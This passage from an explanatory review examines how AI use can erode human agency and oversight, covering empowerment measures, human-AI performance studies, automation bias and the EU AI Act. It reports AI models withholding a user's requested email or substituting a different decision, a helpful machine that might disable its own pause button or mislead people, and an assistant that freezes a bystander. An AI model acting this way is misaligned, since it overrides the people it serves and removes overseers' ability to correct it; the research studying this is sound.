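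Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argued in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a machine could do what people intend and still deprive them of control. Safety researchers commonly call a system aligned if it acts as people intend. This standard treats intentions as independent of the system, but people form them partly in response to what others show and suggest to them, including an AI that recommends actions all day. A system that learns to satisfy people can therefore succeed either by doing what they want or by shifting what they want toward things that are easier to provide. Each recommendation may also remove a few options from consideration, until people choose from a narrow range and regard it as their own preference. This could happen even if the system never sought power.

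People who lose control may not notice. Mitelut and colleagues draw on a theory in neuroscience that people feel in control of an action when its result matches what they predicted. This comparison lets a person detect that somebody else moved their arm, but not that somebody else gave them the idea of moving it. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If Mitelut and colleagues are right, a person's objective empowerment could collapse while their subjective empowerment stayed high.

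Mitelut and colleagues also simulated people who interact with simple learning programs. The programs could change people's values drastically even when they had ten to a hundred times less influence than other sources. Real people are much more complicated, so the simulation shows only that the mechanism is possible. Only the argument supports the stronger claim that AI systems will necessarily converge on this mechanism.

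Mitelut and colleagues argue that designers have to make human agency a separate objective, even at some economic cost. They are responding to the objection that a machine that truly served people's intentions would already protect their agency, because most people want to keep it. They add that AI systems will increasingly have to judge whether people are losing agency. But if AI can shape people's intentions without their noticing, people are badly placed to check its judgment.

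Empowerment would not detect this kind of loss. If an AI persuades someone that only the library is worth visiting, all eight rooms remain open and the person still has 3 bits of empowerment. Effective empowerment would fall to 0, but it would also fall to 0 for someone who reached that view alone.

### Trivial options, other people and commitments

Empowerment also counts options that nobody cares about. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged that if an animal in total darkness could make a flash it could see, the measure would favor keeping that ability whether or not it was useful. By the same logic, choosing among eight wallpapers scores 3 bits, while choosing whether to have an operation scores only 1. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) objected that the user must also make an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to look, so two positions can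 get equal scores even though one gives more control over what follows. Turner and colleagues preferred to measure how well an agent could do across many possible goals.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also start from possible goals. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that the person would achieve it, given what the person knows, how well the person chooses and how others behave. In their main version, they square these probabilities, add them up and take the base-2 logarithm. A person who can reach any of eight goals for certain still has 3 bits. But a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between a different pair of goals, has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of the four goals they want. The sum is then 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives 0 bits, while empowerment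 would give 1 bit.

This measure also allows for human error, so having more options is not always better. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular alternative. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, this person has the most power with nine options, and less power with 100 options than with no choice at all. The wallpaper problem remains, because every goal on the list counts equally and somebody has to draw up the list.

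An assistant that widens one person's options can narrow another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that helps one user on a five-by-five grid while a bystander pursues their own goals. "Disempowered" here means only that the bystander has less effective empowerment than they would have next to an assistant that moves at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 generated layouts for each of four kinds of assistant.

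| What the assistant can do | It learns to raise the user's empowerment | It learns to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with the goal it had inferred for the user. In other layouts, an assistant stopped on the bystander's goal or left the bystander trapped in a corner that the user never needed to visit. Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that raised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user's assistant had disempowered the bystander, this joint assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly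 less.

Heitzig and Potham build a fairness rule into the total. Each person adds −1/n to it, where n is the number of goals they can reach for certain, so the first few options count most. Reducing someone from two options to one lowers the total by ½. Giving more options to one person who already has at least two always raises it by less than ½, so it can never justify reducing someone else to a single option. Giving more options to someone who had only one can justify it, since going from one option to three raises the total by ⅔. Gains to several people can also outweigh the loss. If two people each go from two options to eight, together they raise the total by ¾.

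People sometimes want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that can travel to fewer places after having a child, which is no reason for an assistant to discourage them from having one. The hovering spacecraft raises the same problem, because landing ends the flight. Heitzig and Potham answer that the ability to commit oneself is also a form of power, so a machine that refused every irreversible order would reduce a person's power. Their machine would ask for confirmation and then obey. In a simple model where the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, it would ask twice. However, it would withhold the means of self-harm from anyone it judged likely to use them, so a person's freedom to make a dangerous choice would depend on the machine's assessment.

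Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a small grid, where a robot learned in all five runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way of a person whose goal it did not know. They also analysed harder situations, in which the machine might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more goals. It would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, since it could not help anyone afterwards. If it rated its own help highly enough, it might disable the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they raise total human power. But the machine itself estimates that total, and people who cannot pause the machine have no easy way to correct the estimate.

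## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Measuring how much control a person has doesn't show whether that control improves the result. People who want AI to remain a tool expect a person working with an AI to keep outscoring the AI alone, while people who expect delegation or disempowerment think the AI alone will overtake the pair. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to people alone, to the AI alone and to people working with the AI. Without the AI-alone condition, an experiment can show that AI helps people, but not whether the person adds anything to what the AI could do by itself.

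Researchers in this field use "human augmentation" to mean that a person working with AI outperforms the same person working alone. The term refers only to performance, so it can apply even to a doctor who simply signs every report the AI writes.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a lesion needs a biopsy. The AI gets 90 right and the doctor gets 80. The doctor then reviews the cases again, this time seeing the AI's answers, and makes the final decisions. She overrides 12 of the AI's answers, correcting four errors and changing eight right answers to wrong ones. Together they get 90 + 4 − 8 = 86 right, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone.

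For the pair to match the AI, she needed to be right in 6 of her 12 overrides. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she would be right on her own in 8 of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong, so a pair that settled every disagreement correctly would score 98. She and the AI would disagree on 26 cases, made up of 8 where only she is right and 18 where only the AI is. Someone who overrode the AI in 12 of those 26 at random would correct about 4 errors, so she chose hardly better than chance.

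*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the general rule. If the AI does better alone than the person does, and the pair never changes an answer that both agree on, the pair beats the AI exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones. That condition is harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI is right on 99 of 100 cases and a doctor overrides 12 of its answers, she can correct at most one error, so the pair gets at most 89 cases right.

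Campagner and colleagues then looked at seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The AI was a real program in the studies of spinal X-rays and bowel lesions, and researchers simulated it in the other five. The last two columns show how many times a clinician kept their first answer when the AI disagreed.

| What clinicians judged | Clinician alone | AI alone | Both | Stuck to a right answer | Stuck to a wrong answer |
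|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart recordings (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Fractures on spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Lesions in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

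The pair beat both partners in the three studies where clinicians were better alone, and fell between them in the four where the AI was better. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest instead that clinicians overrode the AI too readily, perhaps because they had already committed to a diagnosis. In each of those four studies, clinicians stuck to a wrong answer at least five times as often as they gave up a right one.

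### Hedges' g and the 2024 meta-analysis

Experiments measure different things, such as accuracy, speed or the quality of an essay. To combine them, researchers convert each result into a common unit, usually Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores vary:

g = J × (average of the pair − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

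J corrects for small samples, and with 20 people in each group it lowers g by about 2%. If scores in the biopsy example have a standard deviation of 12, the pair has a g of about (86 − 80) / 12 = 0.5 against people alone and (86 − 90) / 12 = −0.33 against the AI. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels do not measure practical importance, because the same loss of four cases gives a g of only −0.2 if the standard deviation is 20.

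*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

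Vaccaro and colleagues illustrated the difference with two tasks from one team's work. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, and people working with the AI did so 69% of the time. People alone identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, and people working with the AI did so 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

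The results also depended on the type of task. Pairs showed a loss on decisions (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). However, only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and chance could explain the gain.

This analysis is now mostly of historical interest. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), most of the experiments in the analysis used simple classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories), and the pooled averages may not hold for current systems. The results also varied greatly between experiments.

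### The self-updating successor

The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and keep up to date. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes its run of October 26, 2026. The meta-analysis includes only experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots, published in English in peer-reviewed venues. It shares almost no studies with their earlier one.

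The agents start from a set of known papers and follow citations in both directions, and every paper they accept becomes a new starting point. They collected 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and accepted 420 papers, from which they extracted 1,955 effects. An auditing agent using a model family from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked small samples themselves, but they treat this as a sanity check, not proof that the pipeline is accurate.

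Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But pairs did worse than whichever partner did better alone (g = −0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The pattern has not changed, although generative AI is far more capable than the classifiers of 2020.

People gained most from working with AI when the AI alone outperformed them, mostly in decision tasks. Some of that gain may come from people adopting the AI's better answers. Pairs that divided the work also did better, compared with both the person alone and the better partner alone. When the AI explained its output, people gained more over working alone, but the researchers report no matching advantage over the better partner. These comparisons are exploratory. Experiments that divide the work may also differ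 in their tasks or participants, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The main weakness is that only 171 of the 1,955 effects, from 54 experiments, include a score for the AI alone, so the two headline figures describe different sets of experiments. Researchers who test the AI alone may favour tasks it can finish unaided, where a human-AI pair is more likely to fall short. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20. The gain over people alone may be overstated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, possibly because small experiments with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

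Choosing the better partner after seeing the scores also slightly favors that partner, because chance can raise either score. An organization that has to choose beforehand may not know which partner is better, so it can gain from a pair that doesn't outperform the better one.

### Learning when to override

Most experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined the design of the experiments in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition.

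The table shows the effect size (g) for the pair compared with the better partner, grouped by what participants received. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, within which the true value probably lies.

| What participants received | g | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
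| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can check whether the AI was right. This is plausible because people without feedback can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds. But the evidence is tentative. The true effects behind the positive figures could be zero, and the last row rests on 24 effects. No experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the pattern held when the researchers accounted for other characteristics one at a time.

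In three studies with data for each case, participants who had useful signals learned to agree more often with an AI that was better than they were. This is the best support the experiments offer for mutual adaptation, the vision in which the pair's lead grows as they work together, but it covers only the human side. It also raises a problem for human control, since the pair's score then rises partly because the person intervenes less.

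Feedback is also hard to get outside a laboratory. The doctor learns whether a biopsy was necessary when the result comes back, but she may never learn that a lesion she left alone was cancerous, which is the more dangerous mistake.

### Experiments inside firms

Company employees have more at stake than laboratory volunteers. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Participants spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

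Two-person teams without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people working alone without it. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher and teams with AI 0.39 higher, so one person with AI did at least as well as two without it. Among people working alone without AI, technical staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones, but this difference disappeared with AI. Teams with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth, at about 15%, compared with 6% of people working alone without AI.

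However, participants with AI were worse at picking their best idea. Each participant or team came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Teams without AI chose their best idea about half the time, but participants with AI did so only about 37% of the time. AI raised the quality of all five ideas, so the ones chosen with AI were still better on average. But Licklider and Engelbart reserved choosing among options for people. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI users may have chosen worse because a chatbot tends to praise ideas that a colleague would question, or because people understand ideas less well when they did not develop them themselves.

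The experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the employees improved the AI's proposals much or made them worse. Many employees kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposal, so GPT-4 alone might have scored nearly as well. The results appeared in a journal about two years after the experiment, and such delays are a general problem for meta-analyses that include only peer-reviewed studies.

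*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prescribing how people and AI work together improves their results. The participants were 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom could use Copilot, an assistant made by the researchers' employer, Microsoft. Pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs worked as they liked. The others had to meet online, talk the plan through and ask Copilot to draft it from a transcript of the conversation.

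Of the 97 pairs told to use the prescribed method, 71 handed in a plan, compared with 93 of the 97 pairs that worked freely. Among the pairs that handed in a plan, those told to use the method averaged 10.7 points out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the others. The design has serious flaws. All the free-working pairs took part in the morning and all the others in the afternoon. An AI model graded the plans and gave longer ones higher scores, and when the researchers allowed for length, the gap fell from about 5 points to 3.3. Many of the afternoon pairs could not connect to each other at all, so the result partly reflects failed video calls.

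Before a second task, some employees received training that presented AI as a "thought partner", and others received ordinary software training. Their average scores did not differ significantly, and two thirds of the answers received full marks, so the task was too easy to show much. The experiment is a weak test of either method, but it shows that a division of labor that looks sensible on paper can fail in practice. The better results for divided work in the 2026 meta-analysis therefore do not prove that a company can get them by ordering employees to divide the work.

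### When the AI does best alone

In experiments, a person and an AI together often beat the AI alone where the person is the stronger partner, but usually lose to it on decisions where the AI is stronger. The results therefore do not support the claim that the pair always beats the AI. As AI improves, it will become the stronger partner on more tasks, which fits the prediction that it will overtake the pair task by task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* makes an exception for deliberately designed collaboration, such as giving each partner the parts it does best.

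This exception matters because most experiments test a narrow form of partnership. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and in most of the decision tasks the AI had already answered the whole question. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, as Engelbart's architect and clerk divide the work of designing a house. The 2024 analysis also excluded tasks that neither partner can do alone, where a partnership would be most valuable.

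If the AI alone still does best, defenders of the person's role may reply that the experiments should have weighted errors by the harm they do. Suppose 2 of the AI's 10 errors in the biopsy example are missed cancers and 8 are unnecessary biopsies, and a missed cancer is 10 times as bad. The AI's errors then do 2 × 10 + 8 = 28 units of harm. If the doctor's four corrections include both missed cancers, and her eight mistakes are all unnecessary biopsies, the pair makes 14 errors, all unnecessary biopsies, which do 14 units of harm. The pair makes more errors than the AI but does half as much harm. This is still an argument about performance, and it fails if the AI is also better at avoiding the worst errors.

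Beyond that point, the case for keeping the person has to rest on something other than performance. Vaccaro and colleagues mention legal and ethical barriers to full automation, and AI that does not share human values. Others want someone to answer for the decision, or think people should govern themselves even where a machine would do it better. The three-way comparison can measure how much performance is lost by keeping the person for these reasons. In the example, keeping the doctor leads to four more errors in every 100 cases, or 400 among 10,000 patients. The doctor keeps her say in the decision, but the extra errors affect the patients, so anyone who defends her role on grounds of human agency has to explain why her agency should outweigh their health, or show that the patients would also choose to keep her.

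Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone whether she has any agency. The pair scores 90 if she signs everything, and it still scores 90 if she overrides ten answers and is right about five, although she has then determined ten results instead of none. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they record both her own answer and the final one, as in the seven clinical studies. Even then, she has no chance to form an aim of her own, because the experimenter has chosen the question and defined the right answer. The Procter & Gamble employees had more room to do so, since they at least chose which idea to pursue.

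A single session also doesn't measure what happens to the person afterwards. Suppose the doctor works with the AI for five years, loses practice and gets only 70 cases in 100 right when she works alone. Her overrides would probably get worse, and keeping her involved would lead to more errors. An experiment on her first day with the AI would record a score of 86.

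## Experiments on whose decision is carried out

Researchers can test whether a person or an AI determines a result by secretly changing the AI's answer and seeing whether the person's final answer changes with it. Two sets of experiments published in 2026 used this method. Participants could reject the AI's answers, but most of those who used the AI went along with whatever it produced.

### How a person can approve everything and decide nothing

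Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. The bias also occurs in tasks that need no expertise. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that in an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car run straight into an object on the road.

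When an AI chooses which options people see, known as agenda control, even a fully alert person has little say. Suppose an AI ranks 200 job applicants and passes ten to a recruiter, who hires one. She makes a real choice among the ten but has no influence over which 190 were rejected. Tony Bader, a business executive, makes this point in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026).

Defaults and deadlines reinforce each other. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it takes evidence, time and often an explanation to a manager. The doctor who signs 300 reports in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, so checking one doubtful report uses up the time for several others. In war, AI can cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds, which leaves a commander who formally approves each strike little time to examine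 it.

If the program misses a cancer, the doctor's name is still on the report. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She studied accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of an Air France airliner. She concluded that the nearest human operator can be blamed despite having had little control over the machine, and that this protects the technological system. An organization may therefore want a human signature on its decisions even when the signer changes none of them.

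### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. When people offload, by contrast, they hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as they do with a calculator. Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 1,372 participants.

Participants answered seven reasoning questions in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the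 rest, each with a short explanation.

Participants consulted the chatbot on about half the questions. The last two columns show how often they then adopted its answer.

| Experiment and group | Correct without AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (359 people) | 46% | 93% | 80% |
| Second (485 people), no time limit | 47% | 80% | 75% |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 33% | 67% | 72% |
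| Third (450 people), no bonus or feedback | 42% | 88% | 80% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64% | 92% | 58% |

The 80% in the first row overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given its wrong answers anyway. The scores are better evidence. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so bad advice was worse than none. Switching the chatbot's answer changed whether people answered correctly on about 40 questions in 100. Since participants opened the chat on only about half the questions, the switch must have changed the result on roughly three quarters of those.

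Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to whether the chatbot was misleading them.

The 30-second limit lowered scores, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it made people worse at telling good advice from bad. When they pooled all the experiments, the limit roughly tripled the odds that people would adopt a wrong answer rather than correct it, though this estimate is very imprecise (confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88).

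Money and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode wrong advice 42% of the time, against 20% in the comparison group, and followed right advice slightly more often. But they still answered only 45.5% of questions correctly when the chatbot was set to give wrong advice, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave offered the money and feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown. People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

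Participants worked on puzzles with one right answer, in a single sitting, with a chatbot that was wrong far more often than a current one would be. Shaw and Nave also point out that surrender can be sensible, since a person who defers to a more accurate system will usually get better results. A more accurate chatbot would do less harm, but people would have even less reason to check it.

AI advice may also discourage people from withholding judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happened even when the advice was wrong and participants had a financial incentive to be accurate. The study used questions designed to make the AI almost always wrong, so it is unclear whether reliable advice has the same effect.

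### The substituted letter

Participants in the Wharton experiments were only trying to find the right answer. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied people who had already made a decision and just wanted an assistant to carry it out.

In July 2026, 360 American adults played investors with $10,000 in a startup. Each ranked their reasons for supporting the company and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All 360 participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to prepare a cancellation letter. Yang had written all the assistant's replies in advance and randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions.

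| What the assistant did | People | Sent the cancellation | Sent a different letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 60 | 53 | 0 | 7 |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's own earlier reason | 62 | 29 | 0 | 33 |
| Questioned the decision without citing the earlier exchange | 60 | 33 | 0 | 27 |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its opinion first | 61 | 37 | 0 | 24 |
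| Openly resisted | 57 | 34 | 0 | 23 |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment, without pointing out the change | 60 | 7 | 45 | 8 |

With the compliant assistant, 88.3% of participants sent the letter they had asked for. With the assistant that substituted a different letter, only 11.7% did, although nearly as many people sent something. Participants also did not see the substitution as interference. On a seven-point scale of how far the assistant had questioned their decision, they rated this assistant 2.57 and the compliant one 2.52. The assistants that openly questioned the decision, resisted it or offered an opinion scored between 4.02 and 5.00. These assistants also affected the outcome, because many people who met resistance sent nothing, but every letter sent with them was the cancellation.

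It is less clear that the 45 people acted against their own wishes. Yang asked about their final intention only after they had sent the letter, when 34 said they wanted a suspension and 11 still wanted to cancel. The 34 may have read the letter and been persuaded, or they may have missed the change and adjusted their account afterwards. Many participants were not firmly committed to cancelling, since 26 of the 60 people with the compliant assistant also ended up preferring a suspension.

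The result is also limited because the investment was imaginary and Yang tested only one scenario. Participants could send the letter, hold it or ask for changes, but they could not edit it themselves. If they asked for a change of tone, the assistant kept the suspension. It wrote the cancellation only if they objected to the substance. Yang also excluded 125 people who took part during a technical incident on the recruitment platform, when completion times were unusually short. Including them barely changed the result.

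Real models can behave like the scripted assistant. Yang had six models talk a simulated company founder through concerns about a stock market listing. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email to the board. In 90 runs, the models wrote that email 9 times and withheld it 45 times. In the other 36, they wrote an email that replaced the founder's decision with another, such as a delay. In a separate scenario about rehiring a dismissed employee, five of the models complied with all 130 requests when there had been no earlier conversation. Yang designed the conversations to create a conflict, so these counts do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

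### How to detect nominal control

A low override rate does not show whether a doctor checks her cases, but a clinic could find out by planting errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this method and calls the planted errors "canaries". Suppose the clinic slips 20 incorrect draft reports into her pile over a month and intercepts any that she signs. If she catches 18, she is reading the reports, but if she catches only one, her signature is little evidence that a report is correct. The sample has to be fairly large, because a doctor who catches 5 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, since she could catch absurd ones without reading carefully.

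Researchers can also measure the share of overrides that reject a wrong answer, but this share depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. People in the first Wharton experiment overrode 20.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. About half its answers were wrong, so roughly 73% of the overrides rejected a wrong answer. If people overrode at the same rates with an AI that was wrong in 10 cases out of 100, they would override about two wrong answers and between six and seven right ones. Fewer than a quarter of their overrides would then reject a wrong answer, although they would be no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is therefore better to report the two override rates separately.

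A person-swap test replaces the doctor to see whether the results change. In an invented example, two doctors who read 100 photographs unaided disagree about 20 of them. When both see the program's drafts, they disagree about 2. When the clinic switches to a program that recommends biopsies more readily, each doctor changes 15 reports. Replacing the program therefore changes far more reports than replacing the doctor.

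Two careful doctors might also agree because both caught the same mistakes. The clinic can check this by comparing their reports with the drafts, which a rubber stamp would have sent out unchanged. But a good overseer may rarely need to change anything. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone who can intervene but is not a necessary link in each decision. If the system works well, the overseer's results will match the rubber stamp's on most days, so a fair test has to include cases in which the system fails, which the clinic can create by planting errors.

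If researchers only change who makes the final choice, they learn nothing about the 190 applicants the recruiter never saw. To measure the filter's influence, they would have to change the shortlist, for example by adding a strong candidate the AI had rejected, and see whether the recruiter hires that candidate.

### Legal duties of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two people must separately confirm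 the match, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed many of the Act's high-risk obligations in July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

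Ben Green (2022) criticized this kind of rule before the EU adopted the Act, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot do the job the policies give them, so he thought the policies create a false sense of security and legitimize faulty algorithms. Green wanted government agencies to justify an algorithm, and win approval for it in a democratic public review, before adopting it.

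Supporters of Article 14 can answer that it requires more than a human presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* compares it with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 seems to call for a person in each decision. Article 14 requires the oversight to be effective, so it may protect people better. But it only requires overseers to be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and people can be aware of the bias and still have it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* treats the knee-scan trial as an example of a failure that the provision anticipates but cannot prevent.

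It therefore matters a great deal how regulators test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers detect errors and override them correctly. The doctor who signs every report could pass a checklist, because she is trained, knows about automation bias and has a button for rejecting drafts, but she would probably fail a test with planted errors. Langer and colleagues warn, however, that experiments are expensive and need expert staff, and that their results may not apply in other settings. They also fear that without concrete standards, companies could present almost any arrangement as compliant.

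*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into practical questions, such as whether the system offers alternatives instead of a single prediction and whether more than one person oversees each case. A company could answer these questions without measuring whether anyone catches mistakes. If regulators accept such answers, Green's criticism will apply to Article 14 as well. Testing whether people catch mistakes would address part of that criticism, but an agency could still adopt an algorithm that the public would have rejected.

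### AI agents and the people who oversee them

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make oversight harder. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) notes that OpenAI tells users of its agent that they are always in control, but that is true only if the designers give users workable means of control. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current designs instead wear down the people who oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging plans and actions that arrive faster than they can read them. After many requests for permission, they stop paying attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. They also get less practice at the work and may lose the skills they need to check it.

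Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they have no measurements showing that it has happened. Companies train AI systems partly on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favor such output, and later users will find mistakes even harder to notice.

Their remedies fall into six groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
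| Friction at important moments | Users record their own decision before they see the agent's |
| Choice of what needs approval | The agent asks only about consequential actions and presents related changes together |
| Monitoring | Managers plant errors and check whether review times fall while approvals stay constant |
| Training | Users regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Users take breaks and rotate between tasks |
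| Role design | The reviewer gains nothing from approving and has no output target |

Recording one's own decision first protects a person's independence, but it may not improve the results. In the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians recorded their own answer first and often kept it when it was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that the measures could become targets.

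They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a person using a search engine judges the pages it finds, while a person using an agent has to authorize actions as they happen. Some evidence suggests that people do adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupted them more often. These users may be delegating sensibly and watching for trouble, though the figures do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

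Mitchell and colleagues also concede that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A company that adds friction could lose customers to one that does not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competitive pressure to erode human control.

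## What people can do once the AI is taken away

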